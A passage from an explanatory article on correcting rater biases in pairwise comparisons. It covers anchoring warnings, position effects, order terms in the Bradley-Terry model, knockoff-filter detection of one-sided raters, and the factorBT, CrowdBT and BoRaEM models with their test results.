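| Large numbers lower estimates (false) | 641 |

Every group that saw an arbitrary number gave significantly higher estimates than the group that didn't, regardless of which warning it received or when. But the warnings did affect the estimates. Students given the false warning gave higher estimates than the three groups given true ones (p < 0.05), as we would expect if people correct in the direction their theory suggests. The students might instead have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, but Wilson and colleagues think this less likely because the answers were anonymous.

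The true warnings didn't remove the bias, but they may have reduced it. One group was warned only after making an estimate. Its first estimates averaged 745, and it then lowered them significantly, though not enough. If 745 is typical of students without a warning, the three true warnings in the table removed about 45% of the anchoring effect. This figure is rough, because estimates varied widely and no two groups that saw a number differed significantly.

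The warnings were better at convincing students that other people were biased than that they themselves were. On a scale where 5 meant no influence, students rated the number's influence at 5.23 on themselves and 5.53 on others, on average. Those who said it had no effect on them still gave an average estimate of 365, compared with 219 among students who saw no number. Their self-assessments were somewhat informative, since 365 is well below the averages for the warned groups in the table. But a rater's claim to have ignored a feature is weak evidence that the feature had no effect, and this applies to the examiner in Chambers and Cunningham's study who tried to ignore handwriting.

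These students knew little about the number they were estimating, because the researchers had excluded those who claimed to know more. In an earlier experiment in the series, an arbitrary number did not influence students who knew more about the question. Raters who can clearly see which item is better may likewise have little bias to correct. Nobody in these experiments chose between two items, so the results are only an indirect guide to pairwise judgements.

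### Evidence that people can correct themselves

Wilson and Brekke's survey, as Econlib quotes it, found that making people aware of a bias removed it in some studies and made no difference in others. In still other studies, people corrected too little or too much. Researchers therefore can't assume that a new warning will work.

People may also have more insight into their judgements than the stockings study suggests. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients, each with 13 characteristics such as age and cholesterol level. The researchers calculated how much weight each doctor had given to each characteristic. Ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of such weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they had decided. Their own chart was among the three 48% of the time,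 compared with 25% expected by chance.

That result is some evidence that people can report what they rely on. But the doctors were recognising medical considerations they had probably used on purpose. They might be worse at recognising the influence of something they never meant to consider, such as a patient's place in the list.

Timing may matter too, because many studies ask people to explain themselves only after a long series of judgements, when they may have forgotten what they did. In one learning task that Newell and Shanks describe, participants said after each prediction how much they had relied on each clue, and their answers agreed well with the weights the researchers calculated from their predictions. In another experiment, asking these questions didn't affect accuracy. Researchers could ask raters the same thing after each pair, though asking repeatedly about length might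 make them think about it more.

Feedback removed the order bias in Jamieson and Petrusic's experiment with tones. Unlike a warning, it let listeners see which way they were going wrong and roughly how often, so they could try something else. But feedback requires pairs with a known right answer, which are easy to make for tones, possible for factual accuracy, and difficult for judging which essay is better.

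### Is a specific criterion better than an appeal to be fair?

Raters who are only asked to be fair have to discover their own biases. With specific criteria, they know what to look for and may approach the task differently. Examiners get such criteria from a detailed mark scheme, which may be why handwriting often had no effect on British exam grades, though the studies described earlier didn't isolate the mark scheme's effect.

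The results for padded peer reviews suggest that the wording of a question affects how much an irrelevant feature influences ratings. Useless extra text raised ratings of a review's coverage more than three times as much as ratings of how well the reviewer understood the paper. The narrower question about understanding reduced the effect of length but did not remove it.

Asking Wu and Aji's crowd workers to judge accuracy specifically didn't help much, probably because many of them didn't check the facts. If so, they needed to be told what to do, such as look up each factual claim before choosing. The instruction "judge only accuracy" doesn't include a way to check accuracy, and "don't be swayed by style" doesn't even specify what to judge instead.

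This also suggests a better instruction for reducing position bias. If raters choose as Newell and Shanks think the shoppers did, telling them to ignore the order won't change their procedure, but telling them to go back to the first item after reading the second might. This would take longer, and none of the studies described here tested it.

### When is an instruction worth giving?

Instructions are most useful when raters are using a feature on purpose. Someone who marks answers down for spelling because they think it is part of the criterion can stop once they learn it isn't. Researchers should therefore check that raters understood what to judge before blaming a result on bias. If the criterion is as short as "the better answer", adding one sentence about formatting might be enough.

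An instruction to ignore a feature is much less likely to work when the feature has already changed how the item seems to the rater. The cold lecturer actually looked less appealing to the students who disliked him, so there was no separate penalty they could leave out if asked.

Researchers can find out which case applies by giving the instruction to a random half of the raters and measuring the bias in both halves. They can measure the effect of a source cue by swapping the labels, and the effect of length by padding one of two equally good answers. The test has to detect bias in either direction, because researchers who check only that raters no longer favour the padded answer may mistake overcorrection for success.

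Testing whether the instruction works also takes a lot of data. Suppose the bias is 0.5 logits and the instruction halves it, so that the favoured one of two equal items wins 56% of the time instead of 62%. Researchers would need about 1,000 independent choices made with the instruction and 1,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. With 100 of each, they would miss it about six times in seven.

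## How do random order and order terms deal with position effects?

Researchers can correct for position effects without relying on raters to do so themselves. They can randomise the order of the items so that position does not favour any particular one. They can then add an order term to the ranking model to estimate how much position mattered and remove its remaining effect from the scores.

### Random order and both orders

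The simplest method is to choose at random which item in each pair goes on the left. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a comparison of computer voices in Indian languages, used unnamed recordings in random order. Raters had to listen to both recordings before choosing, which should prevent them from picking the first without hearing the second.

Assigning positions by coin toss balances them only on average. An item in 20 comparisons will usually be on the left between 6 and 14 times. If the left side gives a 1-logit advantage and the item is there 14 times, it will win about 59% of its comparisons with equally good opponents, and its score will be about 0.37 logits too high. But a score based on 20 comparisons already has a margin of error of about 0.9 logits, and the imbalance matters less as comparisons accumulate.

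Researchers can remove the imbalance entirely by showing every pair in both orders. Someone who always chooses the left item will vote once for each item, and the two votes cancel. If the same person sees both orders, the researcher also learns which answers changed with the order. However, people who remember the pair may repeat their first answer, so it is often safer to show the second order to someone else.

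Balancing the order exactly may not be worth much extra effort. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested AI judges that graded answers, varying the order in which the possible scores were listed. With ten orderings per answer, random and exactly balanced orders produced grades that agreed with human scores almost equally well, and about three random orderings gave most of the benefit.

### Why random order shrinks the gaps

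Suppose item A leads item B by 1 logit, and being on the left adds another logit.

| Position of A | A's net lead | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 + 1 = 2 logits | 88% |
| Right | 1 − 1 = 0 logits | 50% |
| Each half the time | – | 69% |

Without position bias, item A would beat item B 73% of the time, a gap of 1 logit. Being on the left raises A's win rate by 15 percentage points, but being on the right lowers it by 23, because A was already likely to win. With random order, A wins 69% of the time overall. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit uses only this overall rate, so it estimates a gap of 0.80 logits. Random order therefore puts the stronger item ahead but understates its lead.

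*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple formula for the shrinkage. Let D be the share of raters who choose the first of two equally good items minus the share who choose the second. When two items are close in quality, the measured gap between them is about (1 − D²) times the true gap. For example, if 90% of raters choose the first of two equally good items and 10% choose the second, D is 0.8 and the measured gap is about 36% of the true one.

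| Share choosing the first of two equal items | Bias | Measured gap as a share of the true gap |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.2 logits | 99% |
| 63% | 0.55 logits | 93% |
| 73% | 1 logit | 79% |
| 86% | 1.8 logits | 48% |
| 90% | 2.2 logits | 36% |

A position bias of 0.55 logits, like that among Hunt's gum chewers who didn't see the brands, would hardly matter here. A bias of 1.8 logits, as in Copilot Arena, would make small gaps look about half as large, even with perfectly random order.

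Larger gaps shrink proportionally less. With a bias of 1 logit, a true gap of 3 is measured as 2.61, a loss of 13%, compared with 20% for a true gap of 1. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that results averaged over both orders therefore don't generally fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A leads B by 1 logit and B leads C by 1. The two measured gaps are 0.80 each, which add up to 1.60, but the measured gap between A and C is 1.67, so no set of scores can match all three exactly.

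If raters share the same bias and every pair appears equally often in both orders, the scores still rank the items correctly given enough votes. Shrinkage in the score gaps is a problem when researchers use the scores to predict how often one item will beat another, or when they compare gaps from two studies with different screen layouts.

Ignoring position can also make a ranking model underestimate how well a rater distinguishes quality. Some models estimate each rater's sensitivity, meaning how strongly the rater's choices respond to differences in quality, and give less sensitive raters less influence. Liu and colleagues studied AI judges, which can make hundreds of comparisons each. In one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges in sensitivity when the fit ignored position and 15th when it included position.

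The formula also predicted the shrinkage well in real data. Across 15 AI judges, the correlation between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios was 0.99. Averaging both orders left most judges' sensitivity close to its corrected value. The median was 93% of that value, but one judge's sensitivity was only 54% of it.

### Adding an order term

An order term is one extra number in the Bradley-Terry model:

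logarithm of the odds that i beats j = s_i − s_j + βx

Here x is 1 if item i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, and β is the advantage of the left side in logits. In the example, A's 88% on the left corresponds to 2 logits and its 50% on the right to 0. If s is A's true lead, then s + β = 2 and s − β = 0. Adding these equations gives s = 1 and subtracting them gives β = 1, so the model recovers both A's true lead and the bias.

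The separation works because the model combines the results in logits. *AgentLens* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to scores that AI judges gave to pairs of coding agents in both orders. Half the difference between the two scores measures the agents' difference, and half their sum measures the order effect. Doing this with win percentages would put A 19 percentage points above 50%, which is the same shrunken 69%.

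With many items, maximum likelihood estimation finds all the scores and the order term together. The best fit makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number, and does the same for the total number of wins by items shown on the left.

The order term can also correct results when an item appears more often on one side than the other. If A is on the left in 40% of its comparisons with B, it wins 65% of all their comparisons, and the ordinary model estimates a gap of 0.63. If A is on the left in 90%, it wins 84% overall, and the estimate rises to 1.68. With the order term, the estimated gap is 1 in both cases, apart from random error.

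Random order and an order term work well together. With a bias of 1 logit, researchers using both need about 27% more votes to measure the gap between two closely matched items as precisely as they could without the bias. If they assign positions by coin toss and leave out the order term, they need about 62% more, because uneven numbers of left and right positions add noise. With a bias of 0.5 logits, the figures are 6% and 13%.

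### From electric shocks to home advantage

Statisticians have allowed for order effects in paired comparisons since at least 1952, when Henry Scheffé included them in an analysis of variance. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry "Paired comparison model" lists a 1975 paper by Beaver and Gokhale on order effects within pairs. Beaver and Gokhale considered cases such as a person receiving two small electric shocks, where the first can change the response to the second.

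Davidson and Beaver (1977) gave the model its usual modern form, which multiplies the odds in favour of the first item by a constant. This is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds.

The same model describes home advantage in sport, with the home team in place of the left-hand item. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the guide to the BradleyTerry2 statistics package, applies it to seven baseball teams. Playing at home added 0.30 logits, multiplying the odds of winning by 1.35. Leaving home advantage out of the model made the other teams' estimated leads over Baltimore, the weakest team, 2–3% smaller. The formula 1 − D² predicts a reduction of about 2%.

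In chess, the player with the white pieces has the advantage of moving first. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) analysed 24,888 games from the US Chess Open and let this advantage depend on the players' strength. Excluding draws, White won an estimated 54.5% of games between evenly matched players of average strength and 55.4% of games between two strong players. Letting the advantage vary improved the model's fit, but the 95% interval for the effect of strength reached down to zero.

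Position bias may also vary between pairs. If Day was right that order matters mainly when products are hard to tell apart, a constant order term will correct close pairs too little and lopsided pairs too much. With enough votes, researchers can check this by estimating a separate order term for each kind of pair.

### Which comparisons reveal the order effect?

An order term helps only if the data can separate the advantage of a position from the quality of the items that appeared there. Suppose a company always puts its old products on the left and its new ones on the right. If the old products usually win, either they are better or raters favour the left. Collecting more votes won't show which, because raising the score of every old product has exactly the same effect as raising the order term.

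Showing even one pair in both orders would let the model separate the two explanations, though a precise estimate would need many votes on that pair. Cai and colleagues prove that repeated pairs aren't necessary. Suppose A appears to the left of B, B to the left of C, and C to the left of A, and the left-hand item wins 73% of the time in each pair. Differences in quality alone can't explain these results, because A would have to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. A left-side advantage of 1 logit explains them perfectly if the three items are equally good.

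To check whether any design can separate the order term from the scores, a researcher can trace loops of comparisons that return to their starting item, adding 1 for each step from left to right and subtracting 1 for each step from right to left. The researcher can separate them if the comparisons link all the items and at least one loop has a nonzero total. In the company's design, every loop alternates between old and new products, so the total is always zero. Random order nearly always avoids this problem in a study of reasonable size.

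Researchers who start with a fixed order can sometimes use later data to correct for position effects. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) collected workers' ratings of AI answers, some in random order and some not. It used all the ratings to estimate the effect of position, then adjusted the ratings collected without random order. This kind of correction is less reliable than randomizing from the start, because the two groups of ratings may differ in other ways.

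### When raters favour different sides

A single order term can miss biases that point in opposite directions. Suppose half the raters favour the left by 1 logit and the other half favour the right by the same amount. In the example with A and B, A wins 69% of the time on either side, so the estimated order term is zero and the estimated gap stays at 0.80.

Giving each rater a separate order term accounts for differences in their position bias, if each has made enough choices. Liu et al. and Cai et al. do this for AI judges. Crowd workers may each give only a few answers, so their separate terms would mostly reflect chance.

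Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, handled this by assuming that most raters have no side preference. Their model is:

answer = score difference + rater's side preference + noise

When a rater chooses between two items, the answer is 1 for the left item and −1 for the right. The score difference is the left item's score minus the right item's. A positive side preference means the rater favours the left. Most raters have a side preference of exactly zero.

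This model works directly with answers instead of logits, so a side preference of 0.2 adds 10 percentage points to the left item's chance of winning in every pair. This is a simplification, since Xu and colleagues themselves describe some raters who click one side without looking and others who do so only when they are tired or confused. For raters who do it only sometimes, a single number can only describe their average habit.

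### Limiting false accusations

To find the raters with a side preference, the method starts with every rater's preference at zero, then adds preferences one at a time, usually beginning with those that best explain the answers. If it ran long enough, it would add a preference for nearly everyone, because few people choose the left exactly as often as the model expects. Xu and colleagues decide when to stop with an adapted version of the knockoff filter, a statistical method from Barber and Candès's *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (2014).

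For each rater, the filter creates an artificial copy, or knockoff, of the variable that represents the rater's side preference. It constructs the knockoff without using anyone's answers, but gives it the same correlations with the other variables as the original. If a rater has no side preference, the original and the knockoff are equally likely to enter the model first, whereas if the preference is strong, the original usually enters early and before the knockoff.

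The number of copies that enter before their originals gives a rough estimate of how many raters are wrongly flagged. Suppose that, before some cutoff, the original enters first for 30 raters and the copy enters first for 3. For raters without a preference, the original and the copy should be about equally likely to enter first, so about 3 of the 30 flagged raters, or 10%, probably have no preference. The filter flags as many raters as it can while keeping this estimated share within a chosen limit, which Xu and colleagues set at 10%.

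A test of the method used 150 simulated raters, 50 of whom had a side preference. On average, the method found at least 48 of the 50, and between 9.5% and 12.6% of the raters it flagged had no side preference. The simulated raters seem to have judged all 120 possible pairs of 16 items, while many real raters give far fewer answers.

The limit is also looser when the filter accuses few raters. Barber and Candès give a basic version of the filter and a stricter one. With a 10% limit, the stricter version accuses either nobody or at least ten raters. If the basic version always accused six, its guarantee would allow an average of 1.6 false accusations, or 27%.

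### Who the filter flagged

Xu and colleagues applied the method to several sets of human judgements:

| Question | Raters | Flagged | Flagged raters who always chose one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which person is older? | 94 | 17 | 3 |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 6 | 2 |
| Which college is more attractive to attend? | 340 | 36 | 18 |

In the age task, the researchers knew the true ages. After the correction, several closely ranked photos changed places, and the new order matched the true ages better. This is the best evidence that the method improved the ranking, although it comes from only 30 photos.

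In one image-quality task, 342 people made 52,043 comparisons. When applied to the answers for one of the 15 original images, the filter flagged 20 raters. All of them favoured the left, and 13 had never chosen the right. One had chosen the left 96 times in a row. The researchers checked the website and found that the left button was selected by default, so a rater could submit an answer without choosing anything.

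An order term could reduce the damage from a preselected button, but it can't recover the opinion of a rater who never looked at the images. Starting with neither button selected would have been better, so the interface is worth checking whenever many one-sided raters favour the same side.

### Two raters with the same record

In the reading task, two raters each chose the left text in all six pairs, but the filter flagged only one of them. The flagged rater's choices agreed with the overall ranking in three pairs, and the other rater's in five. Choosing the left item is no sign of bias if it is the better one. A side preference is a better explanation when a rater keeps choosing the left even though other raters' answers suggest that the right-hand item ranks higher on the criterion.

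This is why Xu and colleagues reject a simple rule, such as flagging everyone who chooses one side more than 90% of the time, and use a method that accounts for which items each person saw. But six answers per person are very little evidence. If 346 unbiased people each judged six pairs in random order, about 11 would choose the same side every time by luck. Someone who always clicked left would also agree with the ranking in at least five of six pairs about 11% of the time. So a flagged rater may have been careful but unlucky, and a rater who agrees with the ranking may not have read the texts.

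Short records produced even stranger results in the college task, where three of the flagged raters had given only one, two and three answers. Anyone who gives a single answer has chosen one side every time, so the filter must have flagged such raters mainly for disagreeing with the ranking. That is particularly risky when the question is which college is more attractive, because people can reasonably differ. The filter also flagged someone who had chosen the right-hand college 324 times out of 577. That 56% lean is small, but in a record that long it would arise by chance only about three times in 1,000.

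### Keep the answers or discard them?

The 17 flagged raters in the age task gave 12% of all the answers, and the 36 in the college task gave 23%, so discarding their answers would waste many useful judgements. One rater in the age task chose the right-hand photo in 270 of 360 comparisons. If that rater was paying attention but had a constant bias to the right, each of their answers still provides roughly three-quarters as much information about close pairs as an unbiased rater's would.

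Xu and colleagues keep the flagged raters' answers in their final fit and estimate a side preference for each of these raters. This makes sense for raters with a moderate bias, but not for those who chose the same side every time over many comparisons. Researchers lose little by dropping the latter group's answers, which provide almost no information about the items but still pull the scores closer together in this model.

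A model can also estimate an order term for every rater and pull each estimate towards zero, as Liu and colleagues do for AI judges, instead of dividing raters into biased and unbiased. A rater with one answer would then receive almost no correction, while a rater with 500 would receive nearly all the correction their answers support. For crowd workers, pulling the estimates towards the group's average bias would probably be better, since a preselected button or an awkward layout can push nearly everyone the same way.

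## How does factorBT separate a rater's biases from item quality?

An order term corrects for one incidental feature, position, and assumes that position affects every answer. But raters may also respond to a page's design or a familiar brand, perhaps only when they are tired or can't decide. In 2019, Bugakova and colleagues at the Russian search company Yandex introduced factorBT, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that can include several incidental features. It assumes that raters base each answer on either the items' quality or their incidental features, and estimates how often each rater does one or the other.

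### CrowdBT gives each rater a reliability

FactorBT builds on CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues designed in 2013 for crowd workers of uneven quality. CrowdBT gives each rater a reliability η, the chance that the rater agrees with the true order of a pair. With f for the logistic function, f(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the model is:

P(i beats j) = η f(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η) f(s_j − s_i)

If η is 1, the model is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If η is 0, the rater tends to choose the worse item, and the model treats each answer as evidence for the item the rater rejected. If η is 0.5, each item has a 50% chance of winning whatever the scores are, so the rater's answers have no effect on the ranking.

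Someone who always clicks left will choose the better item about half the time if the order is random. CrowdBT therefore gives this person an η of about 0.5, the same as it gives someone who chooses by coin toss, and treating the two alike loses little.

The loss is greater with a rater who judges half the pairs carefully and clicks left on the rest without looking. When one item is clearly better, this rater chooses it 75% of the time, so η is 0.75. Every choice of a right-hand item comes from careful judgement, but CrowdBT gives it no more weight than a choice of a left-hand item. CrowdBT can still extract some information from this rater's answers, so Bugakova and colleagues go too far when they write that it can't extract any from biased answers, though this is true for raters who always click left.

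CrowdBT also can't be used to determine from the answers alone whether most raters are right, because reversing every score and replacing each η with 1 − η fits the data equally well. Chen and colleagues normally start the fit with every η at 1, which leads it towards the solution where most raters are reliable. In a simulation where raters agreed with the true order only a third of the time on average, this starting point put 11% of pairs in the right order. Setting the starting values from each rater's answers to five pairs whose order was known raised the figure to 90%.

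### The factorBT formula

FactorBT keeps the first part of CrowdBT's formula but replaces the reversed judgement with a response to incidental features:

P(i beats j) = f(g) f(s_i − s_j) + (1 − f(g)) f(r·x)

Each rater has a number g, and f(g) is the share of the rater's answers that are based on item quality. This share is 50% when g is 0 and 88% when g is 2.

The list x describes the pair, with one number for each feature. The number is 1 if only item i has the feature, −1 if only item j has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The list r contains the rater's response to each feature, in logits. To calculate r·x, we multiply each number in x by the matching number in r and add the results.

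Suppose page A is better than page B by 1 logit, but B is on the left and has a familiar design. If a rater's response is 1.5 to the left side and 0.5 to the design, then r·x is −2 for A. A wins 73% of the time when the rater follows quality and 12% of the time when the rater follows these features. If g is 0, the rater follows quality half the time, so A wins only 43% of the time despite being better. If g is 2, the rater follows quality 88% of the time, and A wins 66% of the time.

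When the items don't differ in any listed feature, r·x is 0, and the answers that don't follow quality are equally likely to favor either item. The model can therefore also describe a careless rater with no particular bias.

### Which answers count most?

Whether a rater's answer followed quality can't be observed directly, but the model implies a probability that it did. In the example with g at 0, A has a 36.6% chance of winning because of its quality and a 6.0% chance of winning because of the features. If A wins, there is therefore an 86% chance that the rater followed quality, compared with 23% if B wins, because B's position and design are a more likely explanation for B's win.

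During the fit, each answer changes the scores by the amount it would in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, multiplied by this probability. A win therefore keeps most of its influence if it went against the features, but little if the features could explain it.

FactorBT gives full weight to a choice of the right-hand item by the rater who clicks left on half the pairs without looking. If the two items are equally good, it gives a choice of the left-hand item a third of that weight. CrowdBT would give both choices half weight. On close pairs, factorBT gets about a third as much information from this rater as from an unbiased one, and CrowdBT gets a quarter.

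That is a fairly small advantage. When positions are assigned at random, this rater's overall record is exactly what CrowdBT would predict for a rater with an η of 0.75. FactorBT improves on CrowdBT here only by identifying which answers are more suspect. It should help more when a feature usually appears with particular items, as a company's page design does, because randomizing the order can't balance such a feature.

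### Fitting the model

Bugakova and colleagues estimate the scores and each rater's g and r together by maximum likelihood. They use conjugate gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all these values to improve the fit.

Sparse data can leave some scores without a finite estimate, for example when an essay has won all three of its comparisons. Chen and colleagues solved this by adding a virtual item, which factorBT also uses. Each real item gets one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against the virtual item, and a setting called λ controls how much these results count. If λ is 1 and the essay's opponents and the virtual item all have scores of 0, the essay has four wins and one loss, which gives it a score of 1.39. The virtual item also links groups of items that nobody compared with each other, but the gap between those groups then depends partly on the imaginary results.

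The virtual item doesn't stabilise g and r. If a rater has always chosen the left item, the best fit makes f(g) nearly 0 and the pull to the left very large. This fits the rater's answers perfectly and stops them from affecting the scores. That is appropriate for someone who clicked left 96 times in a row, but the model could also discard the answers of a careful rater whose few choices all fell on one side by chance. Pulling each rater's estimates towards a typical value, as some models with order terms do, would reduce this risk.

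The result can also depend on where the fit starts. Bugakova and colleagues start all scores at 0 and assume that about two-thirds of a typical rater's answers follow quality, or slightly fewer for raters who always gave the same answer. For each feature, r starts at the logarithm of the share of times the rater chose the item that had it, after a small adjustment for short records. This formula may be a misprint for the log-odds, because the logarithm of a share is never positive. A rater who chose the left item half the time would start at −0.69, a bias to the right, when 0 would be the natural choice. The fit can still move away from these starting values.

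### A constant pull or an occasional lapse?

FactorBT is a mixture model that combines two ways of answering. An order term instead adds the feature's effect to the quality gap, so both influence every answer. The table shows how often the better item wins when a feature favours the other item by 2 logits.

| Quality gap | Added term | Mixture, g = 2 | Mixture, g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 logits | 12% | 45% | 31% |
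| 1 logit | 27% | 66% | 43% |
| 2 logits | 50% | 79% | 50% |
| 4 logits | 88% | 88% | 55% |
| 6 logits | 98% | 89% | 56% |

If the feature enters as an added term, a large enough quality gap outweighs it. In the mixture, the better item's win rate has a ceiling (56% if g is 0), because raters miss even an obvious difference whenever they don't look at the items.

The models also predict different changes in the win rate when the feature moves from one item to the other. If g is 0, the mixture predicts a change of 38 percentage points at every quality gap. Xu and colleagues' linear model also predicts a constant change. A model that adds a bias term to the quality gap predicts a change of 76 points for items of equal quality but only 12 points at a gap of 4 logits.

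Researchers can use this difference to choose between the models. Mitchell's whiskey tests fit an added term better, because the first sample's advantage faded as the whiskeys became more different. The mixture suits raters who click one side without looking. If researchers use it for raters who feel a constant pull, it will probably correct close pairs too little and lopsided pairs too much.

### A simulation with a puzzling result

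Bugakova and colleagues first checked whether factorBT could recover values they already knew. They simulated 100 raters and 100 items, chose 400 pairs at random, and had ten raters judge each pair. Every pair had two incidental features. They generated the judgements from factorBT's own formula, so the simulation tested the fitting method but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

Averaged over ten runs, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.92 for the item scores, 0.81 for g, and only about 0.5 for the responses to the two features. Each rater judged about 40 pairs, and on average only half of those answers followed the features, so there was little evidence about any one person's biases.

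The researchers also report a ranking accuracy of 0.51, meaning that the estimated scores put 51% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for random scores. But a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated scores would usually mean that about 87% of pairs were in the right order. Bugakova and colleagues followed the simulation procedure of Chen and colleagues, who also got 87% for CrowdBT when raters agreed with the true order two-thirds of the time on average. The accuracy of 0.51 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.92, and the accuracy looks like the mistake, since Bugakova and colleagues describe the ranking as close to the true one.

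The simulation also used much easier comparisons than real raters often face. The true scores ran from 0 to 99, so 94% of possible pairs had a gap of at least 4 logits. A simulated rater who followed quality would almost always choose correctly on those pairs.

### Reading passages and artificial spammers

The next test used data from Chen and colleagues, in which 624 raters made 13,856 comparisons of text passages, saying which was harder to read. Each rater made at most 40 comparisons. Some passages had a known difficulty level from 1 to 12, so Bugakova and colleagues could check how many pairs each model put in the right order.

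FactorBT was more accurate than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, CrowdBT, Xu and colleagues' linear model and pairwise HITS, which weights raters by how often they agree with the current ranking. Bugakova and colleagues conclude that the real raters had a position bias and that factorBT detected it. But factorBT also gives less weight to careless raters, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that correcting for position bias was the reason.

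The researchers then added artificial spammers who always chose the first passage. Each spammer judged about 22 pairs, as many as the average real rater. They raised the number of spammers in steps until it equalled the number of real raters, and only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable.

These spammers behave exactly as factorBT's model allows, so the test favours factorBT. CrowdBT should also be able to ignore them if the order of the passages is random. But if everyone saw a given pair in the same order, all the spammers would vote for the same passage, and CrowdBT could wrongly rate them as reliable because they agree.

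### Google against Yandex

The last two tests included brand as well as position. Raters compared two pages of search results for the same query and chose the one with more relevant documents. Bugakova and colleagues arranged the tests so that they knew which search engine should win:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Better page | Google's first page | Yandex's first page |
| Worse page | Yandex's fifth page | Google's first page for an altered query |
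| Queries | 133 | 125 |
| Answers | 2,660 | 2,500 |
| Raters | 194 | 194 |

In the second test, for example, Yandex searched for "Tom and Jerry" while Google searched only for "Tom". The raters came from Toloka, a crowdsourcing service owned by Yandex. According to Bugakova and colleagues, the raters tended to favour Yandex. They didn't see the engines' names, but some could recognise an engine by its design.

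For each query, the researchers calculated the probability that the better engine's page would win, then averaged these probabilities. A model picked the right engine if the average was above 50%.

The first test added spammers who always chose the left page. FactorBT and the simplest model, ordinary Bradley-Terry, correctly picked the search engine Google however many spammers there were, while the other models sometimes failed. Only factorBT's estimates were stable.

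In the second test, half the added spammers always chose the left page and the other half always chose Yandex. Only factorBT and CrowdBT picked the right engine, and CrowdBT was more stable. FactorBT was stable here too when all the spammers were of one kind, but Bugakova and colleagues write that mixtures of two kinds need further study.

CrowdBT may have been steadier because the test favoured it. Yandex had the better page for every query in this test, so spammers who always chose Yandex were always right. CrowdBT could count them as excellent raters, whereas factorBT could attribute their votes to the design and ignore them. Adding spammers who always chose Google would have made the test fairer. The Yandex spammers should also have helped the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, but it picked the wrong engine, and Bugakova and colleagues don't explain why.

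These tests also have little data for each number that factorBT estimates. With two features, position and page design, it estimates three numbers for each of the 194 raters. The first test adds 266 page scores, so factorBT estimates 848 numbers from 2,660 answers, or about three answers per number. If every rater favoured Yandex equally, the answers might look much the same as if Yandex's pages were better.

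The search data belong to Yandex, so outside researchers can't rerun these tests or try other models on them.

### Tests on public data

*A General-Purpose Crowdsourcing Computational Quality Control Toolkit for Python* (Ustalov, Pavlichenko and colleagues, 2021) presents Crowd-Kit, a software package that includes NoisyBT, a simpler version of factorBT. According to Toloka's documentation, *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry*, each rater has a skill and a single bias, the probability of choosing the left item. NoisyBT therefore does not model design or brand biases.

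Ustalov and colleagues compared NoisyBT with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model using a measure that is 1 when the top of the ranking is perfect. On the reading passages, NoisyBT scored 0.634 and the ordinary model 0.543. On 2,497 photos, where raters chose which person looked older, NoisyBT did slightly worse, scoring 0.870 against 0.885. The reading result depends on only the top ten passages, so a few changes in rank could alter it a lot.

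Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) released *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, a larger set of age comparisons, partly because existing large datasets were proprietary. It has 9,150 photos and 250,249 answers from 4,091 raters. The raters chose the left photo (125,302 times) almost exactly as often as the right (124,947 times), but individual raters could still have favoured opposite sides and cancelled each other out in the totals.

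Pavlichenko and Ustalov also screened the raters in this dataset by mixing in 200 pairs of people more than 20 years apart in age and blocking raters who failed them. A rater with a mild, constant bias toward the left-hand item would usually pass, while one who often clicked without looking would often fail. The check therefore removes many of the raters for whom factorBT is most useful.

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares the Crowd-Kit version of factorBT with several other models, including the paper's own, BoRaEM, on both public datasets. The table gives the share of pairs that each model ordered correctly.

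| Model | What it estimates for each rater | Reading passages | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Nothing | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| FactorBT (Crowd-Kit) | Skill and bias | 69.5% | 79.2% |
| CrowdBT | Reliability | 70.0% | 79.2% |
| BoRaEM | Sensitivity to quality | 69.6% | 79.2% |

On the reading passages, factorBT improved on the ordinary model by 1.5 percentage points, and CrowdBT, which ignores position, by 2. This weakens Bugakova and colleagues' argument that factorBT did well on these data because it detected position bias. Most of its gain may have come from giving less weight to careless raters. The choice of model made little difference on the ages.

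Shejole and colleagues also added artificial raters to both datasets. Some answered at random, some always favoured one side, and some gave reversed answers. On the ages, BoRaEM and two similar models held up best, followed by CrowdBT and factorBT, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate. On the reading passages, the paper contradicts itself about factorBT, listing it both among the models that withstood the artificial raters and among those that were badly affected.

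### Later models

BoRaEM has no incidental features. It multiplies the quality gap by a rater's sensitivity β, which runs from −1 to 1:

P(i beats j) = f(β(s_i − s_j))

In BoRaEM, a rater with a β of 0.5 chooses the better item 62% of the time when the gap is 1 logit and 95% of the time when it is 6. A CrowdBT rater with an η of 0.75 never chooses it more than 75% of the time, however large the gap. BoRaEM therefore suits raters who have trouble seeing small differences, and CrowdBT suits raters who make mistakes even on obvious pairs. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also adds rater quality to the Bradley-Terry model.

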